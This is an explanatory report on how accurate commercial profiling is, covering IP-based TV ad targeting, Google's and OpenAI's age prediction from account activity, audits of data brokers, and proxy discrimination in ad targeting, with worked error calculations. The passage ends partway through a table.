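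Every organisation involved in the study could benefit from low figures, though that does not make them wrong. Two industry groups, the Coalition for Innovative Media Measurement (CIMM) and Go Addressable, commissioned it. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), AMC Networks, Comcast Advertising, DirecTV Advertising, DISH Media and Spectrum Reach founded Go Addressable. These companies sell television advertising, including ads that go to selected households, and most belong to businesses with their own subscriber records. Truthset sells data-accuracy checks, and its presentation advised advertisers to favour television providers' data and proposed a new product for validating IP addresses.

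### How errors add up

Truthset also estimated how many ads would reach the intended audience if every IP address led to the right home. It used two further figures. Links between postal addresses and emails were right 51% of the time in an earlier Truthset study, in which, as MediaPost's *The Match Game* reports, providers ranged from 32% to 69%. Demographic data were right 43% of the time. Multiplying the two gives

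0.51 × 0.43 = 0.219

or about 22%, which the presentation gives as roughly 21%.

This calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, so that demographic data are right 43% of the time whether or not the email belongs to the address. The presentation does not test this assumption. The share of records correct at both steps could range from zero, if the demographic data were right only where the link was wrong, to 43%, if they were right only where the link was right. People who have kept the same home and email for twenty years are probably easy to get right at both steps, which would raise the true figure above 22%.

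The calculation also treats every ad that follows a wrong link as a miss, although some will reach the intended audience by chance. If the other 78% of ads went to people at random, an advertiser looking for women would reach them about 61% of the time (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.50). For a group that makes up 10% of the population, the figure would be about 30%.

Accounting for errors in the IP address as well gives 0.13 × 0.51 × 0.43, or about 3%. This is the basis of Truthset's claim that three cents of every advertising dollar reach the intended audience. The calculation again assumes that errors are independent, now across all three steps, and the result depends on how the data are linked. If a company linked the IP address directly to an email, there would be only two steps, and the result would be 0.16 × 0.43, or about 7%.

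### The industry's reply

Scott McKinley, Truthset's chief executive, told AdExchanger that the problem was advertisers' demand for as many matches as possible, not matching itself. Sellers do advertise the volume of matches. TransUnion, for example, promoted an improved identity graph by saying that customers might be able to target 54% more IP addresses. The figure does not measure how many of those addresses lead to the right home.

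Companies with login or subscriber data argue that they avoid the problem. Amazon Ads' *How our authenticated graph drives performance for advertisers and relevancy for consumers* reports that its graph reaches more than 90% of US households through links such as shopping accounts and Fire TV registrations, with average match rates above 75%. Both figures rely on Amazon's internal data, and the match rate measures how often Amazon recognises someone, not how often it is right. Logins should greatly reduce linking errors, but when a television is signed in to Tom's account, Amazon cannot tell from the login whether he or his daughter is watching.

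Ampersand, which sells television advertising, makes the stronger claim of "100% in-target delivery" in *New Study Finds IP Targeting Only 13–16% Accurate*, on the grounds that its data come from the companies that issue the IP addresses. Those companies know which household has which connection, but they cannot tell from this who is in front of the screen.

Similar claims go back at least a decade. According to Solomos and colleagues, Drawbridge, a company that linked devices without logins, claimed its graph was 97.3% accurate. AdExchanger's *When Evaluating Cross-Device Graph Technology, Look Beyond Match Accuracy* points out that what sellers call accuracy is usually precision, which a company can raise by linking only the devices that are easiest to match.

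There seems to be no independent public test of Amazon's or Ampersand's figures. The closest is a July 2026 study by Adstra and the media agency InterMedia. PPC Land's *IP-based CTV targeting fails 3 in 4 times, Adstra study finds* (2026) reports that only 23% of residential IP addresses reached their intended geographic target. The study also found that 71% of television device IDs stayed consistent from month to month, compared with 57% of IP addresses. However, the 71% appears to cover only IDs that Adstra had already rated highly, and an ID can stay attached to the wrong household for months. Adstra used another company's data, but it has a commercial interest in the result because it sells identity data.

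Outsiders struggle to measure how companies track people across devices because they rarely know which devices belong together. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking research, lists this as an open problem, along with the variety of secret methods for linking devices.

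## Predicting age from search and viewing habits

Google and OpenAI use account activity to estimate whether someone is under 18. People rarely learn what a platform has inferred about them, but these companies notify users they classify as minors because those users' accounts change. An adult wrongly classified as a minor can contest the result.

### Google's system

Google has predicted users' ages in Europe since 2020. In *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe*, Kroeber-Riel (2025) explains that accounts there start with some restrictions. If a user says they are 18 or over, Google runs the account's information through a model to confirm this. If the model can't confirm it, the restrictions stay.

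In summer 2025, Google began using age prediction on a small set of users in the United States. *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* (Brooks, 2025) gives the types of information a person has searched for and the categories of YouTube videos they have watched as examples of signals. YouTube also lists the age of the account, and a Google help page adds whether the account has a form of payment. These last two signals have little to do with taste, since a ten-year-old account with a credit card probably belongs to an adult, whatever its owner watches.

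YouTube uses the prediction regardless of the birthday on the account, so inferred data can override stated data. When Google estimates that a user is under 18, several things change:

- Search turns on SafeSearch, which filters explicit results.
- YouTube adds reminders to take breaks and go to bed, limits repeated recommendations of some kinds of content, and blocks age-restricted videos.
- Google stops personalising ads and restricts sensitive ad categories. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Use Machine Learning To Determine Age For Ads & More*, this extends to ads that Google places on other companies' sites and apps when it uses account information.
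- Maps turns off Timeline, its record of where the user has been.
- The Google Play store blocks apps restricted to adults.

Google tells users by email and in its products what has changed and how to appeal. Adults can appeal by uploading a government ID or a selfie or, in some cases, by using a credit card. Google does not mention telling users which searches or videos led to its age estimate, so they can contest the estimate only by proving their age, not by correcting the evidence.

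Marketing-Interactive's *Google to roll out age assurance tech in SG* reports plans to introduce the system in Singapore in early 2026. On September 14, 2026, Google announced a gradual rollout in Canada and gave the same two examples of signals. The Canadian Press' *Google to begin using age assurance tech to identify underage accounts* (2026) notes that Meta has a similar system, which looks for clues such as birthday celebrations.

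Google calls its method "age estimation". McConvey (2026), in *Google rolls out age inference in Canada*, questions the label, because an international standard treats age inference as a separate method that relies on verified information. Google's method doesn't fit the definition of age inference well either, because a search for a cartoon, unlike an entry on the electoral roll, is not verified information.

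### OpenAI's system

In OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company announced that it would predict the ages of people who use ChatGPT, and acknowledged that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle. The rollout began in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals:

- how long the account has existed
- the times of day when the person is usually active
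- patterns of use over time
- the age the person stated

A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about. Google's examples are mostly about what people look for, while several of OpenAI's are about when and how people use the service. An account that is inactive during school hours and busier in the holidays could belong to a pupil, even if its owner never mentions school.

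If the model predicts that someone is under 18, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, risky viral challenges and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting, and restricts sexual, romantic or violent role play. It also shows no ads. Since August 2026 these restrictions have been part of a version called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that ChatGPT applies this version automatically if people say they are 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

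OpenAI repeats its predictions, so it can move an adult who has used the full version for months to the teen version. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it, so people who dislike having their behaviour analysed for this purpose can end it by verifying their age, if verification is available for their account.

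### What is known about errors

An age-prediction system can miss a minor or mistake an adult for one. Judging it requires both error rates, because a system that flagged everyone as a minor would miss no minors but would misclassify every adult.

Google's announcements describe the system as working well in other markets, but neither they nor OpenAI's launch post give either rate. In August 2026, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, said that OpenAI had published no such data, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

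The only public error rate came from the Wall Street Journal. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that the Journal found OpenAI's system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI replied that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

About 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would mean about 12 million teenagers mistaken for adults if every teenager's treatment depended on the prediction. Fewer would get the adult version, because those who state their real age go into the teen version anyway. The rate may also have changed since, and the Journal's figure does not include adults wrongly flagged as teenagers.

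Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes an independent test of whether the system detects minors who lie about their age. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then posed as young teenagers. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, during and after school hours, about subjects such as starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. In some messages, they said they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

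This test doesn't give an error rate, because it used only a few accounts, all run by testers playing a role. A model that relies on long-term patterns might also need more than a week to estimate age. Still, OpenAI had said it would default to the teen version when it was unsure or had incomplete information, and that seems to cover an adult account that is a few days old and whose user claims to be 13.

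Evidence about adults flagged as minors is weaker still. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teen version, but gave no count. Biometric Update's *Google applies age verification algorithm to Google Search* reported that about 116,000 people had signed a petition against YouTube's system. That figure measures opposition to the system rather than how often it makes mistakes.

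Complaints can't show how often an age-prediction system is wrong. An adult mistaken for a minor has a reason to complain if they lose access to something, but a fifteen-year-old mistaken for an adult gets no notice and has no reason to report the error.

### What Australia has measured

Australia funded a trial of age-checking technology, and the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025) covers systems that infer age from facts or behaviour. Its main finding is that age inference is "viable and effective in a variety of use cases".

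But the evaluators only reviewed documents, interviewed providers and looked at public information. They did not test any of these systems or check their accuracy, so the summary's statements that several providers achieve high accuracy in real use must come from the providers' own claims.

Many of the signals in the trial were also stronger than anything in a search history. Australians must be 18 to vote, for example, so a match with the electoral roll is good evidence of adulthood. The evaluators treated general browsing behaviour with caution unless a provider combined it with other evidence. The trial therefore offers little support for predicting age from searches and videos alone.

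Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report from the country's online safety regulator, includes a survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. Among those whose child had a YouTube account before the law took effect, 48.5% said the child still had one. For Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, the figure was between 64% and 69%.

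The most common reason children still had accounts was that the platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, which 67% of their parents reported. The regulator had also received some complaints about platforms blocking people aged 16 or over, but it did not think this was widespread on any platform.

These results cover every method that platforms used, including face scans, and the survey depends on what parents know, so we can't calculate an error rate for prediction from behaviour from them. They do suggest that in the first weeks, the children whom platforms missed far outnumbered the older users whom they wrongly blocked.

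### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, 10% of which belong to people under 18. It uses a model to score every account and flags those above a threshold. The model misses 12% of the minors and flags 5% of the adults.

Of the 10 million minors, the platform flags 8.8 million and misses 1.2 million. Of the 90 million adults, it flags 4.5 million. The share of flagged accounts that belong to adults is

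4.5 / (8.8 + 4.5) = 0.34

About a third of the people who receive a notice are adults, even though the model classifies 95% of adults correctly, because there are nine adults for every minor. The model's overall accuracy is 94.3%, compared with 90% for assuming that everyone is an adult.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as with the Bing searches for cancer symptoms. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen with the same model and accounts. The second row is the example above.

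| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Share of flagged accounts that belong to adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 3.0 million (30%) | 0.9 million (1%) | 11% |
| High | 1.2 million (12%) | 4.5 million (5%) | 34% |
| Low | 0.6 million (6%) | 9.0 million (10%) | 49% |
| Very low | 0.2 million (2%) | 18.0 million (20%) | 65% |

Each step down the table finds fewer additional minors and flags more additional adults than the step before. Moving from the first row to the second flags two more adults for each additional minor found. The next step flags 7.5 more adults per additional minor, and the last flags 22.5. Reducing both missed minors and wrongly flagged adults would require a better model, because moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other.

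The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. OpenAI has said that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflict, which is a reason to set a low threshold. Commercial interests may favour a higher one, because Google stops personalising ads for the people it flags and OpenAI stops showing ads to the people it flags.

The proportion of adults among flagged accounts also depends on how many minors give their real age at sign-up. Suppose 8 million of the 10 million minors do, so the platform already restricts their accounts. The model then has to find only the other 2 million. With the same error rates, it flags 1.76 million of them and the same 4.5 million adults, so 72% of the people it flags are adults. This assumes that minors who lie about their age are as easy to detect as other minors, but some may also try to behave like adults.

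Error rates also vary by age, which an average doesn't show. People's searches don't change suddenly when they turn 18, and the model by Hu and colleagues often put under-18s in the next age group up. Adults aged 18 to 20 are probably the most likely to be mistaken for minors. If the example includes 5 million adults of that age and its model flags 40% of them, they account for 2 million of the 4.5 million errors. Only about 3% of older adults would then get a notice.

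Some providers in the Australian trial ignored inferred ages close to the boundary, for example between 17.5 and 18.5, and sent those users to a face scan. This avoids some mistakes but requires more people to show their faces.

### Whom the system is likely to misjudge

The companies haven't published error rates for different kinds of users, so what follows is an estimate based on the signals they use.

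Shared accounts can cause both kinds of error. If a child watches cartoons on a mother's YouTube account, the model might classify the mother as a minor. It might instead give more weight to her credit card and how long the account has existed, and treat the child as an adult. Even if the model correctly detects one user's age group, applying it to the whole account misclassifies the other user.

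Parents' and teachers' histories can resemble those of minors even when no minor uses their accounts. A father who looks up how to factorise a quadratic equation makes the same search as his daughter. A teacher preparing worksheets asks ChatGPT about the same books as her pupils do, and her busy hours and holidays follow the same school calendar.

Adults who like video games, animation or pop music aimed at teenagers can also be mistaken for younger people, as happened with the older people whom Zaman and Garimella's language model classified as younger. TechRadar suggests that late-night use may also get adults flagged, which could affect people who work night shifts, such as nurses.

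A model has little data for estimating the age of an adult who has just opened an account, because they have no long history and may not have added a payment method. It may also have little data on adults who regularly delete their history or have no credit card. If the platform restricts accounts when it is unsure of the user's age, these adults will have to prove their age more often than others.

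Minors can look older for the opposite reasons. A teenager who follows the news and writes software may have few childish searches. If a teenager opened an account years ago with a false birth date, the account's age and the stated age, two of the signals OpenAI lists, both suggest an adult.

### The dispute over age prediction

Supporters argue that prediction spares most people an identity check. In the example above, asking everyone for proof would involve all 90 million adults, while prediction affects 4.5 million, some of whom might not mind the restrictions enough to appeal. Kroeber-Riel, a Google vice-president, argues that requiring ID from everyone would undermine privacy, exclude people who have no documents and create a false sense of security. She recommends matching the check to the risk, with light checks for news or travel and stronger ones for adult content or alcohol.

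Google also says that its system collects no new information. That may be true, but the system uses existing information for a new purpose. Someone who searched for a film last year did not expect the search to affect which apps they could install.

The deeper objection is that age prediction encourages surveillance. A platform can most easily confirm the ages of people it has watched for years, so it has a reason to keep detailed histories and users have a reason to let it. The Australian evaluators were generally favourable to age inference, but they warned that continuous monitoring in systems tied to accounts could lead to profiling, and that a company might reuse the inference for other purposes. They were more comfortable with systems that make one decision and then discard the data.

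Critics also object that people must hand over documents when the system misjudges them. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," wrote one Reddit user quoted by TechRadar. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or the ID, and that Persona deletes them within seven days. But OpenAI does receive a date of birth or an age estimate, so a user who gave a false birth date for privacy might have to reveal the real one to leave the teen version.

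An appeal can also go wrong, because a selfie check is another prediction, made from a face. eSafety notes that such checks make more errors near the age limit, so an 18-year-old whom the first system misclassified could also fail the selfie check. A minor could also pass. In Australia, some platforms let users repeat a face scan more than ten times, although good practice is no more than five. If a 15-year-old had a 10% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be 41% over five attempts and 65% over ten. Repeated scans of one face are not really independent, so the true figures would probably be lower, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of passing.

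The consequences of being misclassified depend on what the prediction controls. An adult whom Google misclassifies loses access to some settings, videos and apps but keeps the account. Under Australia's law, a 17-year-old wrongly classified as under 16 could lose an account altogether. Canada's government has proposed a law that would make social media platforms block under-16s, at least temporarily, but it has not yet decided how platforms would have to check people's ages.

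## How accurate commercial profiles are

Google and OpenAI publish almost nothing about how often their age predictions are wrong, but researchers have audited other commercial profiles. The researchers find out what a company has recorded or inferred about a group of people, then compare it with what those people say about themselves. Most of the audits used data from 2014 to 2022, and some of the products tested no longer exist.

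### Audiences sold by data brokers

An advertiser who wants to reach men aged 25 to 54 can rent a ready-made audience from a data broker. Brokers build these audiences by labelling cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a browser. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested more than 90 such audiences from 19 brokers. In late 2016, the researchers matched the cookies to members of Pureprofile, a paid survey panel, who had stated their age, gender and interests. They then counted how many people with each label had the trait.

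| Audience | Brokers | Average share correct | Share of population | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 14 | 42% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Men aged 25 to 54 | 11 | 24% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 6 | 11% | 10% | 1.07 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 9 | 26% | 18% | 1.43 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 10 | 32% | 18% | 1.77 |
| Interested in sports | 14 | 87% | 67% | 1.30 |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82% | 48% | 1.71 |
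| Interested in travel | 16 | 73% | 56% | 1.30 |

Lift is the share of people labeled with a trait who actually have it, divided by the share of the population that has it, so a lift of 1 means the labels are no more accurate than picking people at random.

The brokers may look worse than chance in the first two rows only because the baselines are too high. Half of the population is male, but the panel may have had more women than men. If only 40% of its members were men, a label that was right 42% of the time would be slightly better than guessing. For the second row, the researchers could test most brokers only on men aged 25 to 44. By the paper's figures, these men make up about 18% of internet users, so 24% is a modest improvement on chance.

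The results for interests probably overstate the brokers' accuracy. A panel member counted as interested in travel if they wanted to travel at least once or to read about it, while the population figure is the share of Australians who own a passport.

The label "male" was right for 51% of people in households without children and 37% of people in households with them. The researchers attribute the gap to shared devices. Sharing can make a label uninformative, but that alone would only lower its accuracy to the share of men in the panel, so another likely reason for the 37% is that most panel members with children were women.

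The researchers also paid six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's ad to Australian men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of the ads reached such men, 2.2 times the share expected by chance, and the platforms ranged from 40% to 72%. Each platform chose the websites as well as the data, which may explain why they did much better than the brokers' labels alone.

Neumann later told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that cookie-based audiences were still often inaccurate. Truthset's 43% accuracy figure for demographic data is consistent with this.

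### Brokers' records seen through Facebook

Until October 2018, advertisers on Facebook could target people by attributes from data brokers, such as income or the kind of car they drove. Users could not see these attributes. Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues revealed them by running a separate ad for each of the 507 attributes available in the US (*Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, 2019). Facebook showed each ad only to volunteers who had that attribute in their profile, and a browser extension recorded which ads each volunteer received. The volunteers then rated how accurate those attributes were.

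The 183 people who completed one survey rated 1,432 attributes from the data brokers Acxiom, Epsilon, Experian and Oracle. They called 40.5% of these attributes "not at all accurate" and 40.6% "completely accurate". For attributes that Facebook had collected itself, the figures were 25.3% and 51.7%. More than 90% of people with any broker data had at least one attribute that was entirely wrong.

Accuracy varied by subject. Volunteers rejected 61% of the attributes about cars and 47% about income and wealth, but only 26% about purchases, which brokers can often learn about from loyalty card data. One profile listed an unemployed student as a top-level executive.

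The study has no baseline, so it cannot show whether the brokers did better than chance. For example, volunteers called 27% of the car attributes completely accurate. If a typical car attribute were true of 5% of Americans, that would be more than five times the rate expected by chance. Much of the brokers' information also comes from offline sources such as vehicle registries, so the study reflects what companies add to a browsing history more than what they infer from one.

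Oracle described its demographic data as "self declared" and not inferred. Even if a person answers honestly, the data will be wrong if a company attaches it to someone else's browser.

### Profiles that platforms show their users

Google used to show people the age range and gender it had on file for them. Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues (2018), in *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings*, asked 501 online workers to copy this page into a survey and state their real age and gender. Google kept one profile for its own services and another for its ad network. These are the results for the 397 people who were logged in:

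| | Right | Wrong | No answer shown | Right when Google gave an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, Google services | 66% | 5% | 29% | 93% |
| Gender, ad network | 74% | 8% | 18% | 90% |
| Age, Google services | 67% | 9% | 24% | 88% |
| Age, ad network | 65% | 16% | 18% | 80% |

The last column can be calculated from the first two. *Quantity vs. Quality* (Bashir, Farooq and colleagues, 2019) says the study found that Google's answers were right 65% to 74% of the time, but those figures count people for whom Google gave no answer as failures.

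Logged-in users may have told Google their age and gender, so these results are not a clean test of inference. The 84 logged-out users are a better test, but a small one. Google showed a gender for only 22 of them and got 18 right. It showed an age for 18 and got nine right.

*Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 158 Americans in late 2022. Google had the right gender for 95% of the people it classified and the right age range for 89%. All of these people were signed in, so details they had given Google may again account for much of the accuracy. Google was wrong about the gender of all four non-binary participants, and it placed eight of the 29 people aged 18 to 24 in an older group.

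Bashir and colleagues collected interest profiles from Google, Facebook and two data brokers, BlueKai and eXelate, for 220 people in the US and Pakistan. Facebook listed an average of 524 interests per person, BlueKai 422, Google 42 and eXelate nine. Each participant rated 20 interests drawn at random from their Google, Facebook and eXelate profiles. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of them.

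The other 73% of interests were not necessarily false, since someone can have a mild interest in cricket. The researchers also did not ask people to rate interests from a stranger's profile, so the study can't show how much better than chance the 27% was. Their comparison between companies is more informative. For most pairs of companies, one profile covered a quarter or less of the interests in the other, so the companies' profiles of the same person were quite different.

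For the typical participant, sites visited in the previous 100 days could account for at most 9% of the interests in the profile from Facebook or either broker. Browsing and searches together could account for 45% of the interests in Google's profile. The other interests may have come from older activity, other devices or bought data.

### Who is missing or misread

Some people have no commercial profile. For *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022) selected 35,720 registered voters in North Carolina, split equally among four ethnic groups with the same mix of ages in each. They uploaded the voters' names and addresses to Experian, paid about $518 for age data, and compared the ages with those on the electoral roll.

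| Group | Correct age | Wrong or uncertain age | Person not found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Black | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Asian | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 23% | 27% |

Accuracy varied even more by age. Experian had the right age for 80% of the oldest white voters but only 32% of Hispanic voters under 26. Within each group, its data was also less accurate for people in poorer areas.

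The differences between ethnic groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and local poverty. In their model, a white man of average age in an average area has a 40% chance of a missing or wrong record, compared with 55% for a similar Hispanic man. The paper describes the Hispanic man as 83% more likely to have such a record, but 83% is the increase in the odds. The probability is 37% higher.

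The table does not count an age as correct if Experian marked it as an estimate. Counting accurate estimates raises the figures to 71% for white voters and 62% for Hispanic voters, which narrows the gap. The study covers only one broker and one state, and it leaves out people who are not registered to vote, who are probably even harder to find.

*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in five field tests of 15 brokers. People with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be right. The researchers link this to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own, both of which give brokers more signals. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Klein's *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality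 skew digital profiles* reports that the team also found no correlation between price and accuracy.

Tucker's *Algorithmic exclusion* (2023) uses the term for cases in which an algorithm cannot make a prediction about someone because data are sparse or missing. Algorithms also misclassify people who leave plenty of data. Nautilus' *Google Thought I Was a Man* describes women whom Google classified as men because they searched for web development, finance and science fiction. Zaman and Garimella's language model made the same mistake with women who asked about coding.

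### Why an audience that is mostly wrong can pay

Suppose 10% of the people who receive a shop's catalogue order something, and a broker offers an audience in which 15% would. The label "buyer" would be wrong for 85% of that audience. If each catalogue costs 80 cents, the data add 10 cents per person, and each order brings in $10 before these costs, using the broker's audience would still raise the shop's average profit per catalogue from 20 cents to 60 cents.

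| | People chosen at random | Broker's audience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catalogues sent | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Orders | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Income from orders | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Catalogues and data | $8,000 | $9,000 |
| Profit | $2,000 | $6,000 |

A lift of 1.5 triples the profit, because the income from the extra orders is much larger than the cost of the data. The shop does not need to know which 1,500 people will order.

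The same audience can be a bad purchase when advertising is cheap. If an online ad costs one cent and the data add another cent, reaching one buyer costs 10 cents with random targeting (1/0.10) and about 13 cents with the audience (2/0.15). Data reduce the cost per buyer only if they raise the hit rate by a larger percentage than they raise the price per ad.

In a 2019 study, Neumann and colleagues applied this test to typical prices. Targeting raised the cost of a thousand banner ads by 151%, from $1.67 to $4.20, which is more than the 123% improvement that the ad-buying platforms achieved. The cost of a thousand video ads rose by only 58%, from $11.98 to $18.90, so targeting paid for video. The cost of reaching a thousand people in the intended group rose from $6.30 to $7.12 with banners and fell from $45.21 to $32.03 with video.

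Bought data also compete with cheaper methods. Neumann and Tucker's *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective for reaching the 'right' customers?* examined ads aimed at people who make IT decisions for companies. Targeting ads by advertisers' or publishers' own data, or by the subject of the page where the ad appeared, worked better than both bought audiences and random selection.

Even a real lift may overstate the benefit, because some people in a well-chosen audience would have bought the product without seeing the ad.

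### Using the same profile to judge one person

Suppose the shop's broker selected its audience of 10,000 from a city of 100,000 people, 10,000 of whom are buyers. The audience contains 1,500 buyers and misses the other 8,500. Classifying everyone in the audience as a buyer and everyone else as a non-buyer would be correct for 83,000 residents, compared with 90,000 if everyone were classified as a non-buyer.

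The shop needs only an average over thousands of people, and each mistake costs it 90 cents. If the label were "will fall behind on the rent" and the numbers were the same, a landlord who turned away everyone with the label would be wrong about 85% of them, and each of those people would lose a home. Starting from a base rate of 10%, the landlord would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 to be 90% sure that one applicant would fall behind, and being in this audience has a ratio of about 1.6.

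Missing records can do similar harm. Kaplan and colleagues cite a Covid-19 vaccination scheme that used Experian to verify people's identity and turned some away because of gaps in the data. The scheme solved the problem by vaccinating people whether or not it could verify their identity, rather than by collecting more data. The researchers tested a marketing database, which US law keeps separate from those used for credit, housing and jobs. However, they note that companies may use marketing data to check identities.

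### How errors persist

Brokers buy from one another, so a mistake can spread. In the profiles that Bashir and colleagues collected, BlueKai's largest suppliers included two other brokers, Acxiom and Experian. If one broker wrongly lists a man as a smoker and two others buy the record, a fourth company sees three sources that agree. If 20% of people smoke, and smokers are three times as likely as non-smokers to be listed as smokers, the company should put the chance that he smokes at 43%. It would put the chance at 87% if it treated the three records as independent. If the first broker later corrects its record, the copies may still be wrong.

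Records also go out of date. Venkatadri and colleagues asked volunteers about every broker attribute they had not called completely accurate, and 24% of these attributes had probably been more accurate in the past. Two people had bought children's food when they had children at home or looked after them, and others had bought supplies for a pet they no longer owned. But most of the wrong attributes had apparently never been right.

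People who could correct mistakes in their profiles rarely know about them. More than 90% of the participants in the study by Bashir and colleagues had never heard of BlueKai or eXelate. BlueKai let people see their profile and opt out, but not edit it. Google and Facebook allowed edits, and 17% of the American participants said they had edited their profiles, but the interests listed there were no more relevant than those in other people's profiles.

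Advertising can also produce evidence for a wrong guess. Suppose a woman clicks on 1% of the car ads she sees and would click on 3% of ads for running shoes. A platform that takes her for a car enthusiast shows her 1,000 car ads and no shoe ads. It records ten clicks on cars and none on shoes, which seems to confirm the guess. Facebook said that one reason it listed an interest was that the user had clicked on a related ad, so this loop is possible, but none of these audits measured how often it happens. A platform can break the loop by showing some ads at random.

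Other profiles change more often. Reitinger and colleagues found that the number of attributes in a typical Google profile changed 28 times in a week. Frequent updates could remove errors, although 69% of the new interests fell into a category or subcategory already in the profile.

### Oversold, or intrusive because it is wrong

These audits may show that the industry sells much less than it promises, though this is truer of the audiences advertisers buy from brokers than of the large platforms. A broker's gender label can be about as accurate as a coin toss, more expensive data isn't better, and targeting a banner ad can cost more than it saves. Bashir and colleagues suggest that stricter privacy rules would therefore cost advertisers less than they fear. However, Google was right about most signed-in users, and even the brokers' audiences for age and interests did somewhat better than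 random selection.

The other reading is that profiling is intrusive because it is wrong. A false record can affect someone who has never heard of the company that holds it, and errors disproportionately affect people who are young, poor or from an ethnic minority. Neumann and Tucker's presentation *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* suggests that privacy, in the sense of protection from accurate profiling, is a concern of the rich, while inaccuracy may matter more to people on low incomes. This reading explains why a product that works well enough for a shop can still harm the people it describes. It applies less to profiles used only to choose ads, where an error usually leads to an irrelevant ad.

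The two readings are compatible, because one concerns a profile's value to the buyer and the other its harm to the person profiled, but they lead to different remedies. If the main problem is error, companies should collect more data about the people they now profile inaccurately. That would make a 22-year-old Hispanic voter easier to identify at a clinic, but it would also make an undisclosed pregnancy or religion easier to infer. Accurate profiles can be intrusive too, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a company should have made the inference.

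## Unequal treatment through proxies, and the law on inferred traits

In many countries, the law forbids employers, landlords and lenders from treating people worse because of traits such as sex or ethnicity. Deleting those traits from a system's inputs is rarely enough to comply when the system uses browsing and search histories, because other signals act as proxies for the deleted traits.

### How two permitted signals recover a deleted trait

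Suppose a platform shows an ad for mechanics' jobs to the users it considers most likely to click. It has 1,000 users, half of them women, and in the past 10% of men and 2% of women clicked on such ads. The platform deletes gender from its data but keeps two permitted signals: whether someone reads a fashion site and whether they read a football site. Of the women, 70% read the fashion site and 10% read the football site. Of the men, 10% read the fashion site and 70% read the football site. Among people of the same gender, the two habits are independent and unrelated to interest in the job.

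| Sites read | Women | Men | Share who click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion only | 315 | 15 | 2.4% |
| Both | 35 | 35 | 6.0% |
| Neither | 135 | 135 | 6.0% |
| Football only | 15 | 315 | 9.6% |

The model learns that people who read only the football site click most, because nearly all of them are men. If the platform shows the ad to the 330 people with the highest predicted click rate, it reaches 315 men and 15 women. With the gender field, it would reach 330 men. Deleting gender therefore lowers the men's share from 100% to 95%, whereas a random selection would be 50% men.

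Banning the fashion site as well would help only a little, because the model would then favour the 400 people who read the football site, 88% of whom are men.

Nobody in this example set out to exclude women. An advertiser who wanted to could use the same signals on purpose.

### Targeting a group without naming it

Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, argued that an ad should be judged by who is in its audience, whichever fields the advertiser used to select them. Their measure compares the share of a group that an advertiser targets with the share of everyone else:

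representation ratio = share of the group targeted / share of others targeted

The disparity is this ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger. They suggested 1.25 as a reasonable limit, which mirrors the "80% rule" used to detect discrimination in US hiring. In the example above, the platform picks 3% of the women and 63% of the men, a disparity of 21. The calculation should include only people for whom the ad is relevant, so a shop selling men's clothes can still advertise mostly to men.

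The researchers tested three ways of choosing an audience on Facebook. An advertiser could select people by attributes, of which Facebook offered more than 1,100 standard ones and hundreds of thousands of narrower ones. To see how the standard attributes related to ethnicity, the researchers used voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race:

| Attribute | Group | Representation ratio |
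| --- | --- | --- |
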